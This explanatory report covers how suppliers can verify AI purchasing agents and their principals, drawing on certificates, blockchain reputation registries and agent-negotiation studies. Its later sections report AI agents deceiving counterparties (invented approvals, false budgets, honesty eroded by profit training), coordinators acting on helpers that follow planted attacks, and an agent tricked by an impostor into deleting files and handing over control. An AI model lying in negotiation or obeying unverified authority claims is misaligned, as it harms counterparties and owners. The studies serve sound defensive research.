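An ordinary website certificate shows only that the site's operator controls its web address. For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also checks which legal entity is behind the site. Applicants paid extra and waited days or weeks, and for years browsers displayed the company's name beside the address. A supplier would want something similar from a service that vouches for an agent's principal.

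In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll's company cost $100, and an extended validation (EV) certificate in its name cost $77 (Willison, 2017). Apple's Safari browser then showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address. According to Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018), the process took Carroll less than an hour.

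Comodo had issued the certificate legitimately and took at least four months to revoke it, as Carroll noted on mozilla-dev-security-policy (2018), a public mailing list about certificates. By April 2018 another issuer had also given a certificate to Kentucky's Stripe, Inc. When one participant on the list objected, another replied that this second certificate fully met the EV guidelines. Both certificates were accurate, since a Stripe, Inc existed in Kentucky, but readers would have taken them to mean a different company.

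People also took little notice of the name. For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google hid the name from 1 percent of users of Chrome's main version for two weeks and compared them with another 1 percent who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. Both groups submitted forms on 43.5 percent of visits to EV sites and were about equally likely to let the browser fill in their card details. The only clear difference was that people who saw the name clicked on it more often, perhaps by accident.

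The researchers also showed 1,242 people in the US and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page on which the country code next to the company name was correct, wrong or missing. Changing or removing the code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt logging in, and at most 8 percent in any group remarked that it looked odd. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* announced that Chrome 77 would show the company name only after users clicked the lock icon. Chrome's security team conceded that no single study proved the display useless.

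Sectigo's *Why Do Browsers and Academic Research Say Different Things About EV SSL?* (2019) argues for EV certificates, which Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, sells. It cites research from two universities that found sites with EV certificates were much less likely to be used for crime such as phishing. Both findings can be true, because criminals may seldom bother to get the certificate, and it still protects nobody if visitors don't notice that a fake site lacks one.

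Software can check for certificates more reliably than people can, because ordinary code can refuse every order that arrives without one. But code that compares only company names would accept the Stripe registered in Kentucky as readily as a person would. It has to compare the registration number and place of registration with the expected ones, which the supplier may not know at first contact.

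### What buyers pay for in one online market

The seals and the EV badge don't show whether sellers and buyers use certification sensibly when the certifier does inspect the goods. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards by 60,386 sellers, from June to December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which a buyer can't inspect online. Sellers had paid the grading company PSA to certify 3.8 percent of the cards. They had graded another 33.3 percent themselves, at no cost, with phrases like "near mint", and made no claim about the condition of the rest.

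Sellers with good feedback tended to grade cheap cards themselves, while sellers with weak feedback tended to pay for certification of expensive ones. Among cards that sold, a one-unit rise in the seller's reputation measure was associated with a price, relative to the market, about 8 percent higher for self-graded cards and about 7 percent lower for certified cards. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that well-regarded sellers choose to sell more certified cards at thinner margins, but their model doesn't predict this.

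The model explains the rest with two costs, the certification fee and the future business a seller loses by making a false claim. Suppose a good card is worth *V*, a bad one nothing, and 30 percent of cards are good. A card without a claim sells for 0.3 × *V*. A seller who passes off a bad card as good gains the other 0.7 × *V* but loses, say, $50 of future business once the buyer complains. Lying loses the seller money if 0.7 × *V* is less than $50, so buyers can believe this seller's word on cards worth up to about $71. If certification costs $20, honest sellers in the model pay for it on cards worth more than $100. Between $71 and $100, they make a claim that buyers only partly believe.

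A firm at first contact has no reputation with the supplier to lose, so in the model its promises aren't credible at any price. It has to pay someone to vouch for it, or stay out of the market if the fee is more than the sale can cover. Certification can then help the firm build a record, although Kido and Ohtsubo couldn't test this because they had no data that followed sellers over time.

They also assume that a bad card never passes certification, an assumption that failed for TRUSTe. And a card stays in roughly the condition the grader found it in, while the firm's finances may collapse within days of being checked.

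### When sellers can't do without the certificate

Mano and colleagues simulated a data market in which 30 percent of sellers were fraudulent and buyers noticed only 30 percent of the frauds. Good data was worth 1 to a buyer and cost 0.4, while bad data did 2 in damage. Without a certifier, buyers lost an average of 0.21 a round. With a certifier that verified sellers' identities, shared records of fraud and caught 90 percent of bad data before the sale, they gained an average of 0.54 after paying a fee of 0.05. Buyers did better without the certifier only when fraud was rare and the fee was high.

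The identity check mattered a great deal because, without it, sellers excluded from the market could return under new names. When they all did, the buyers' gain fell to 0.30, even though the certifier still tested the data and shared the records.

In a version where sellers chose whether to join and paid the certifier's fee, 68 percent of honest sellers joined. When Mano and colleagues raised the fee from 0.05 to 0.2, the same share stayed, although members then earned 0.39 a round, slightly less than the 0.40 they would have earned with no certifier. They couldn't leave because buyers preferred certified sellers and bought almost nothing from anyone else, including honest newcomers. Mano and colleagues conclude that something other than the market has to restrain the fee.

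The researchers didn't calibrate the simulation to real data, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size. One of the three researchers works for the Data Society Alliance, which promotes the proposed organization. The simulated certifier also does its job honestly whoever pays it, so the results don't show whether a real one would.

### Certifying the agent itself

A third party can also vouch for how the agent behaves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for this. Hsu is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, and several co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. A profile covers one deployed agent with its model, tools and permissions. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what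 controls limit it.

Every profile has the same form, but the evidence behind it comes in three levels:

- **Asserted:** the company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent.
- **Validated:** the company tests the agent in its own systems.
- **Verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the result.

Each part of a profile can have its own level, and the headline is the lowest of them. If an assessor verified the purchasing agent's controls but the firm only asserted what the agent may order, the supplier would see "asserted" as the headline.

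A firm might claim that a manager approves every order the agent places. Under the proposal, if the logs show that she accepts every order unchanged and almost instantly, the profile must class the agent as working without that approval. A new model version or a new tool can void the profile, and in the sample profiles even an unchanged agent needs a new profile after a month.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, what would count as a conflict of interest, or whether a registry should spot-check the results. TRUSTe was left to decide these questions for its own seal. The proposal is a working draft, and the next step is to compile profiles for real agents. A supplier would also need a separate identity credential to know that the agent writing to it is the one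 in the profile.

### What US regulators told banks

On 8 September 2026, FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime bureau) and four other regulators published guidance on digital credentials. Biometric Update described it as a joint statement permitting banks to accept verifiable credentials when they identify customers. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio saw it as a way for banks to establish whom they trust to vouch for a buyer.

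The regulators' text is narrower. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* consists of two new answers and one revised one, about identifying people who open bank accounts. It covers neither AI agents nor companies. A bank may accept a mobile driving licence or another government-issued digital credential if:

- the credential is unexpired,
- it shows nationality or residence,
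- it carries a photograph or a similar safeguard, and
- the bank's own procedures allow it.

The existing rule neither requires banks to rely on such credentials nor forbids them from doing so, and the answers don't change any legal requirement. If the credential shows signs of fraud, the bank must take them into account.

FinCEN's definition is also written for a human holder. The credential is stored on a device, and the user unlocks it with something like a PIN, face or fingerprint. A purchasing agent working while the manager is asleep can't unlock it in the way the definition describes.

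The revised answer covers credentials from private issuers, which would include companies like Indicio or Shufti. A bank may use these credentials, but it must still reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is, and it remains responsible for making sure that the issuer authenticates people as thoroughly as the bank itself would. The rule doesn't bind a supplier of servers, which can choose which issuers to trust. If the supplier wants the issuer to cover the $80,000 when a credential is wrong, it has to get that promise in a contract.

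## Public registries and records of past conduct

The sellers in the simulated data market needed their certifier even when it raised its fee. Some engineers want to avoid that dependence. They think no company should decide whom strangers may trust, so identities, customer feedback and the results of independent checks should go into a public record that anyone can read and add to.

Suppose the firm in the example has paid 200 invoices on time through one online marketplace. If the marketplace closes the firm's account or scores it wrongly, the firm has to start elsewhere with no history, and a supplier outside the marketplace may never see the 200 payments. With a public record, the firm would keep its history wherever it traded, and anyone who doubted a score could recalculate it from the same entries. Companies could still sell scores, but none of them would own the data, so they would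 compete on how well they interpreted it.

The main attempt to build such a record is ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and other blockchains that run the same kind of program. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, its first draft, argued that Google's A2A protocol lets agents find and message each other but assumes they already trust each other. They wanted each agent to have an identifier that it could use everywhere and that no authority could take away. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal. The first registries went live in January 2026 and now run on more than twenty blockchains.

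A later draft, published by Ethereum, says that checks should be stronger when more value is at risk, with examples ranging from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis. Customer feedback is the lightest kind of check, so even under this standard a supplier shouldn't ship $80,000 of servers based on good reviews alone.

### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which its owner can transfer like any other digital collectible. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The entry also names a wallet for payments, which the owner can change only with a signature from the new wallet.

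Reviewers post feedback to the reputation registry as a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and optionally a link to a longer file, which can include proof of payment. They can withdraw their feedback, but the original stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply. By design, the registry publishes no official score.

The early drafts required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, so an agent could have shut out unhappy customers. The deployed version lets any wallet rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and operators can't rate it themselves.

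In the validation registry, an agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job after putting down a deposit that it forfeits if it lies, or it might check a cryptographic proof that a certain model produced the output.

The standard leaves it to the reader to decide what to make of all this. A careful supplier's software might:

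1. Look up the purchasing agent's number.
2. Ask the agent to sign a message with the wallet in its entry, since anyone can quote somebody else's number.
3. Check when the entry last changed owner.
4. Read the feedback about payment from reviewers it has some reason to believe.
5. Look for a validator's report on anything that a validator can check.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

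*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study of more than one blockchain, covers every registration and piece of feedback on three chains from launch to 13 May 2026. An earlier dataset, Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), covers 980 feedback records from 197 addresses.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
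| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and at least one service listed | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

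Most of the 173,473 registrations don't seem to lead to a working agent. On Ethereum, 53 percent never linked to a file, and 446 transactions created nearly half the agents in batches. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Even the low percentages in the table may be too high, because the researchers counted any agent that listed a service as having a live one. Some bulk registration is harmless, though. One platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

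The feedback would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5, and others used it for scores out of 100. On Base, 730 entries give an agent's revenue, with values up to about 5,000, in the same field that other entries use for ratings.

A single rating can also move an agent's average as far as the rater likes, because the contract accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m* changes the mean to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. A developer could easily prevent this by taking the median or ignoring numbers outside the normal range.

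Missing evidence is harder to fix. Between 95 and 100 percent of the feedback records that Xiong and colleagues could check contained neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 payments use. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or used a free service, but nothing in the record shows that they dealt with the agent.

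A dollar pays for about 370 ratings on Base. One top rating was typically enough to lift an agent's average above 90, which the researchers took as a threshold for trust. Among agents whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70, so there has been little to steal so far. On an $80,000 order, a thief could gain about 30 million times the cost of a rating.

In the standard's defence, it never recommended a plain average. Its summary function requires the reader to name the reviewers who should count, and according to the drafts, services that rate the reviewers were expected to emerge. But at first contact, the supplier has no list of reviewers it trusts, and Xiong and colleagues found no such reviewer ratings in place.

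### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay for its first transaction. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent each reviewer that money, then who first funded the sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same wallet and combined groups across the three chains. They counted everyone in such a group as a Sybil identity.

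A common source of money is evidence of a common owner, but far from proof. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange can have the same funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. Combining data from several chains makes this problem worse if an exchange uses the same address on more than one of them. The paper's abstract says the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour, but its method section calls the groups only candidates.

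The reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more plausible. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of the chain's feedback. Most of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. The funding test alone would have missed these 80 because the money reached them through a smart contract. The test can therefore miss linked reviewers as well as wrongly link unrelated ones.

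Coordinated reviewers aren't necessarily selling praise. The flagged feedback raised the median affected score by 7 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 10 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the groups could be automated monitoring services that use many wallets. A supplier should count such a group as one reviewer, whatever its motive.

The test flags 713 of the 770 feedback records on Base that include proof of payment, the same share as among records with no evidence. The researchers conclude that these proofs mean little because nobody verifies them and reviewers can enter anything. But their appendix traces 668 records to real payments into the escrow of Virtuals Protocol, the system for trade between agents. The reviewers may have cited other people's payments, paid agents they controlled, or been genuine customers whom the test flagged wrongly. The study can't distinguish between these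 possibilities because the escrow payments don't identify the agent that the customer hired.

So the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. The paper's figures for agents left without feedback also vary, for example from 72 to 78 percent on BNB Smart Chain. The Ethereum result depends most on the funding test, because the flagged reviewers wrote only 37 percent of the feedback there, compared with about 95 percent on the other two chains. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, too few for a supplier to rely on even if all were independent.

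### Why newcomers have to pay to be believed

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained why a bad record may not deter cheating when people can change their names in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), before AI agents could trade. In their model, strangers meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can take a new name at any time. A cheat with a bad record can return as a newcomer, so a community can't punish cheats by treating them worse than newcomers. If it treats newcomers well, cheats face almost no penalty.

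Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where people can easily replace their identities, no stable arrangement supports much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers immediately, but would keep out anyone who expected to gain less than the fee. The community could instead give each person one free identity that they can't replace, but somebody would have to check that nobody gets two.

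Suppose the supplier makes every new buyer pay in advance for its first eight orders, at $80,000 each, before offering credit. An honest firm that needs the servers gives up 30 days' credit on each order, worth about $660, or $5,280 in total. A thief has no use for the servers and resells them for $70,000, losing $10,000 on each order. After eight orders the thief has lost $80,000 to steal goods worth $70,000, so the fraud loses money. The rule works because it costs the thief about 15 times as much as the honest firm. It won't deter a real business that needs all eight orders and then decides to default on the ninth.

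ERC-8004 undermines this protection because its identities can be transferred. Singh warns that an owner can sell an old identity with a clean history, and the buyer gets its reputation. An honest firm that has given up $5,280 to build its record could sell it to a thief for $20,000, and both would come out ahead. The supplier can check the registry for a recent change of owner, but it won't see one if the thief buys the whole company or just the private key.

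*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a design that charges newcomers and limits the damage from fake ones. The system records how much each agent is willing to risk on each other agent, and allows a payment only if a chain of these commitments connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused trust to cover it. Suppose honest agents have together placed $20 of trust in a group of dishonest ones. Even if the dishonest agents create 10,000 more identities and praise each other, the honest agents can't lose more than $20. Each payment reserves its amount of trust until the buyer gives feedback, so two payments can't rely on the same $20.

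A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee to join and receives an equal amount of trust. Each satisfied buyer then adds trust equal to the payment. The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The blockchain fee for a typical payment was 4 to 21 cents.

A new seller of $80,000 servers would have to pay an $80,000 fee or work up from small sales. The design also limits only what buyers can lose to sellers, so a supplier that gives credit would need a version that limits its losses to buyers. Somebody also has to choose the first trusted agents, from which all other trust grows. The guarantees depend on these agents being honest, so whoever chooses them is a small version of the gatekeeper that public registries were supposed to remove.

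### What a good record leaves out

A record of 200 invoices paid on time is some evidence that the firm *will* pay, and it gives the firm a reputation to lose.

An agent's record of past conduct is much weaker evidence of its authority than of its skill. If the principal's board cuts the agent's limit to $25,000, the agent's 200 good reviews won't reflect the change. The record may also combine orders that the agent placed for different principals, and a customer rating doesn't show whether any order stayed within its principal's mandate. Even as evidence of skill, the record goes out of date, since a new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

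The firm's past payments are also weak evidence of whether it has money today. In the five-supplier example, all five can read the same excellent history, and none can report a missed payment until the invoices fall due. The size of past payments matters too, because two hundred paid invoices of $50 total $10,000, and a thief might pay that much to look trustworthy for an $80,000 order.

An agent's reputation on one chain also doesn't carry over to others. Only 629 of the agents in Xiong and colleagues' data declared registrations on two or more chains, and among the 159 rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were unrelated. An agent that cheats on one chain can therefore start over on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes linking an agent's registrations, but Xiong and colleagues would first fix the feedback on each chain,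 because shared scores would spread the manipulation from the weakest chain to the others.

### Repairing the registries

Xiong and colleagues want the standard to define a unit and a range for each label, and to replace the plain mean with a summary that one entry can't distort. They would limit how much each reviewer counts, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They would also limit groups of reviewers who share a funder, and make more influential feedback more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if their feedback is false.

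Their most important proposal is that every review should refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify. This would stop people from rating agents that nobody has paid. It wouldn't stop a seller from paying itself through a second wallet, which is nearly free, as the fictitious x402 payments showed. Fake reviews are expensive only if the seller can't get all the money back. If an escrow service kept 5 percent of each payment, for example, faking an $80,000 history would cost $4,000. The payment record is also useful for a buyer who wants credit, but only if the buyer paid on a blockchain, so a firm that settles its invoices by bank transfer would have no record to show.

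Some companies already filter the data themselves. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. According to RNWY, a company that writes about the standard, the standard's co-author Davide Crapis suggested in February 2026 that independent "watchtowers" should monitor agents. Suppliers would then again rely on companies that vouch for strangers, and would face the same questions about who pays those companies and who checks their accuracy. But rival watchtowers would all work from the same public entries, so a supplier could compare their scores and switch.

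The validation registry was meant to provide stronger evidence than reviews, but Xiong and colleagues couldn't study it because it wasn't running on any of the three chains. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, while a working group finished the method for checking reports from secure hardware. By September, according to Singh, the registry's developers had withdrawn it for rework, and teams that needed validation were using services from particular companies instead. The standard was still a draft.

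Zhang, Luo and Kate count more than 550,000 registered agents by October, about three times as many as Xiong and colleagues found in May, though the October count may cover more chains. Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised their paper after the team replied.

Some developers have built validators that could connect to the registry once it returns. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one of them describes a design for computing jobs. The worker locks up a deposit and submits a result, which anyone can dispute. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to one step of the calculation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. The system checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This suits work that a computer can repeat exactly, but recalculation cannot settle whether a manager approved the server order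 or whether the firm will have $80,000 in 30 days.

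## Whether language-model agents tell a claim from a proof

Many suppliers will use their own agents to deal with purchasing agents. Before anyone checks a register, a supplier's agent could ask who approved the order, what the firm needs the servers for and how it will pay, then reject the order if the answers are inconsistent, as an experienced salesperson would on the phone. If a language model can do this well, many of the mandates, deposits and certificates are a waste of money. If it accepts claims without proof, even good credentials help little unless ordinary software outside the model refuses any order that arrives without them.

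In the earlier example, ninety payers in a hundred bring in $720,000 and the ten non-payers cost as much. If the agent's questions catch a share *s* of the non-payers and wrongly turn away a share *f* of the payers, the supplier makes $720,000 × (*s* − *f*) on the hundred, so the questioning is profitable only if *s* is larger than *f*. An agent that catches half of the non-payers and turns away a tenth of the payers earns $288,000. An agent that accepts everyone earns nothing, and one that refuses people at random earns nothing on average.

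A model that believes false claims can also weaken a good credential check. The earlier check stopped six of the ten non-payers and was worth $432,000. If the model decides when to require the check, and half of those six persuade it to make an exception, the value falls to $216,000. Impostors can try again, too. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each conversation starts afresh, a thief who writes 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting the servers.

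### Haggling over rice and soap

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a bar of soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and these limits always left room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Depending on the trial, both agents knew each other's limit, only one did, or neither did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played 320 trials against a copy of itself.

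GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and scored the agents from 0 to 4 on honesty and credulity, terms the researchers use as metaphors. An honesty score of 0 meant the agent lied outright about its own limit, 1 meant it made misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant it kept quiet without lying. A credulity score of 2 meant the agent weighed the other side's claims critically, and 3 meant it tended to trust them. When only one agent knew both limits, it scored about 1.0 to 1.3 on honesty, and the other agent scored 2.25 to 2.7 on credulity. When neither knew the other's limit, credulity was lower, between 1.4 and 2.1.

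The agents that misled the other side gained nothing by it. The uninformed agent, which didn't know the other's limit, took 58 to 70 percent of the available gain, although standard theory predicts that the informed agent takes most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the false claims weren't credible enough to move the price. The uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price without making any claim to support it, and the informed agent gradually conceded.

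A false approval does much more damage than a false price limit, even if a supplier's agent might half believe a stranger and still hold out for a good price. A buyer who wrongly believes that the seller can't go below $1.95 for rice overpays by less than a dollar, while a supplier's agent that wrongly believes a manager has approved the order ships $80,000 of servers.

Training for profit made the agents less honest. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own gains, and the trained sellers' honesty scores fell by as much as 0.7. Trained sellers also raised the average price by 35 to 47 percent of the gap between the two limits, depending on the training method. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Firms will want purchasing agents that get good prices, so suppliers have some reason to expect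 unfamiliar agents to be less honest. The evidence, however, comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

No trial offered any way to verify a claim, so the results don't show whether an agent would ask for proof or prefer a buyer who had it. No item was worth more than $5. Each model interacted only with copies of itself, and the judge was one of the five models.

### Invented approvals and misstated budgets

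*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the supplier's problem because its count of lies includes invented authority. Thirteen models negotiated with each other over a job offer, a licence and the price of a service, in exercises adapted from business-school courses. GPT-5 compared each transcript with both sides' private instructions. It counted a lie when an agent stated as fact something the instructions contradicted, such as a false budget, or made up a fact to gain leverage, such as an approval from a boss the instructions never mention. A vague remark that money was tight didn't count. The paper reports only the total, so readers can't tell how many of the lies were invented approvals.

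Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per hundred messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok 4 about 11. Several models lied far more when they were negotiating over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 lies per hundred messages to 50, and o4-mini from 6 to 47, though Gemini 3 Pro lied less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the increases occurred because most arguments about price concern costs, deadlines or rival quotes that the other side can't check. An agent asking a stranger for credit also makes mostly claims that the stranger can't check.

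Across 3,270 deals that covered several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took about 3 percentage points more of the gain. This doesn't show that the opponents believed the lies, since models that lie more may also bargain harder.

The exact rates depend on the judge. Two people scored 96 of the transcripts, and GPT-5's lie counts correlated fairly well with their average (0.755). But when eight different models judged all the transcripts, they agreed only weakly on the number of lies.

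When GPT-5 bargained over a property with business students who had just taken a negotiation course, it got about 60 percent of the gain. That is evidence that it can get a good price, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could spot an impostor through conversation. An impostor may agree to any price because he doesn't intend to pay.

### Working out what a seller gains by cheating

An agent that can work out whether a stranger would profit from cheating doesn't have to judge the stranger's words. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in simulated markets for expert services, where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't, as with a car mechanic. GPT-5.1 played all the roles, with four sellers and four buyers in each market. Each buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big. A cheap repair cost the seller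 2 and fixed only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and fixed both. A successful repair was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed away kept 1.6.

Under one rule, sellers had to charge for the repair they really did, so their profit margins showed whether they had a reason to cheat. Sellers with no particular instructions charged an average of 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the thorough one. At those prices a seller earns 2 on the cheap repair and 1 on the thorough one, so a selfish seller would always do the cheap one. Every buyer went to these sellers, even though with selfish sellers half the buyers would pay 4 for a repair that didn't work, and the average buyer would gain 1, less than the 1.6 for staying away.

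Sellers instructed to maximise their own profit charged on average 5 and 9 for the two repairs. Their margin on each was 3, so they had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong repair, and buyers who got the right one would have gained 3 on average. No buyer went to them. These sellers often planned to cheat anyway, so the buyers avoided a loss, but they did so by looking at the price and ignoring the sellers' incentives.

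In markets that ran for 16 rounds, without the rule about charging, competition brought prices down until nearly all buyers took part. Profit-maximising sellers still planned the cheap repair at the high price almost every time. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds didn't reliably help. With profit-maximising sellers, recognition lowered the buyers' combined earnings in a market from $160 to $55, while staying away would have earned them $102. With uninstructed sellers, recognition raised the buyers' combined earnings from $103 to $184.

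The rule that worked best made sellers liable for fixing the problem. Under it, every buyer took part regardless of the sellers' instructions, although many sellers still overcharged. This favours the views that give the supplier someone to sue or a guarantor who will pay, since those protect a supplier whose agent judges badly.

The experiment covers one model and a fairly artificial game. The agents chose prices and repairs from a menu and never talked, so they never had to judge a false statement.

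*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. The agents ran on GPT-4o, by now an old model. Sellers misrepresented quality when only buyers' ratings restrained them. Deception fell in a second version, where a seller could put a deposit behind an advertisement and a buyer who found the advertisement false could pay a small fee to claim the deposit.

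For example, a seller that spends $2 on a bad product and sells it as a good one for $10 makes $8, but with a $9 deposit it loses $1 if the buyer makes a claim. The buyer doesn't have to detect the false advertisement beforehand, because the market's code compares the advertised quality with the true quality after the sale. For the server order, nobody can make that comparison until the invoice is due.

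### Trusting a name

A stranger's agent usually gives a name, and the name of a well-known model or company may earn it trust that it doesn't deserve. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a coordinating agent that gives work to four helper agents. In each task, three helpers served the user and the fourth ignored a danger, followed a planted attack or tried to gain control. The coordinator could see a label for each helper, such as which model it was or whether it came from the coordinator's own model family. The researchers could change the label without changing the model. They wrote 1,890 tasks and collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, whose coordinators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

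Across eight systems that ran on the same platform, the coordinator obtained the risky helper's answer in 26 percent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 75 percent when they were reversed. The risky answer decided the outcome in 18 percent of tasks with true labels and 25 percent with reversed ones. When another helper contradicted the risky answer, the coordinator still acted on it in 72 percent of cases on average, and in at least 48 percent in every system.

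The researchers also tried proving to the coordinator that the labels were genuine, as a credential does. They tested this with one coordinator, MiniMax-M3, on three platforms, and the score for harm at the end of the task rose on all three, in the worst case from 17.6 to 24.1. The proof apparently made the helper's advice more convincing, although a genuine label only identifies the model and is no evidence that its advice is safe. Similarly, a supplier's agent that sees a valid certificate for the firm's name may become less careful about checking the firm's approval or its ability to pay.

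Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores. Requiring a check before any change to the user's files helped on two platforms but mostly made things worse on the third. None of the three defences lowered the harm score on every platform.

Early corrections worked much better than late ones. The risk still spread in 13 percent of tasks when contradicting evidence changed the coordinator's decision before the first action, compared with 57 percent when the change came afterwards. For a supplier selling servers, the equivalent cutoff is when the servers leave the warehouse.

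The helpers worked inside one user's system, and a supplier's agent might be more wary of strangers. In the paper's worked examples, the group of helpers changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference there. A language model scored the runs, although it agreed fairly well with experts on the 96 runs they also scored.

### What happened when people tried it

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email, chat accounts and computers, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, often trying to trick them. One researcher posed as an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account was the same as before and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own files and handed over administrative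 control. The agent could make the right check, but no software required it to.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fall for such tricks. In another case, the agents recognised an attempt at manipulation and rejected it.

*The Wall Street Journal* tried something similar in its newsroom in late 2025, with a small shop run by Anthropic's agent. Staff gave the agent false company documents, and it stopped charging for its stock.

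DataDome got fake agent identities past roughly 80 percent of the sites it tried, but it sells protection against such fakes, so it has an interest in a high figure. The test also concerned websites' filters, and no language model was deciding whom to believe. It is still a useful warning to anyone who wants to move that decision out of the model, because ordinary software also lets impostors in if nobody has programmed it to check identities.

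The newest model in these cases and experiments is probably GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, and by late 2026 the leading AI companies had released better ones. Those may judge strangers better, but thieves can use them too. Among the models tested, newer ones weren't clearly more careful. In the haggling trials, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on credulity than GPT-5.2 when only one side knew both limits. In the experiment with labels, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on contradicted advice in 49 percent of cases and Kimi K3 in 92 percent.

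### Recording what someone has checked

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that agents summarising messages for one another tend to keep a claim but weaken or drop the label "unverified". So even if the supplier's sales agent notes that nobody has confirmed the manager's approval, the agent that releases the servers may read only that the manager approved.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that the program making the decision can read it directly. For the server order, the supplier's record might look like this:

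| Claim | Evidence | Status | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm exists | Entry in the company register | Verified | Tomorrow |
| The manager may order for the firm | Statement signed with the firm's key | Verified | End of the quarter |
| The agent may place this order | Limit of $90,000 signed by the manager | Verified | End of the month |
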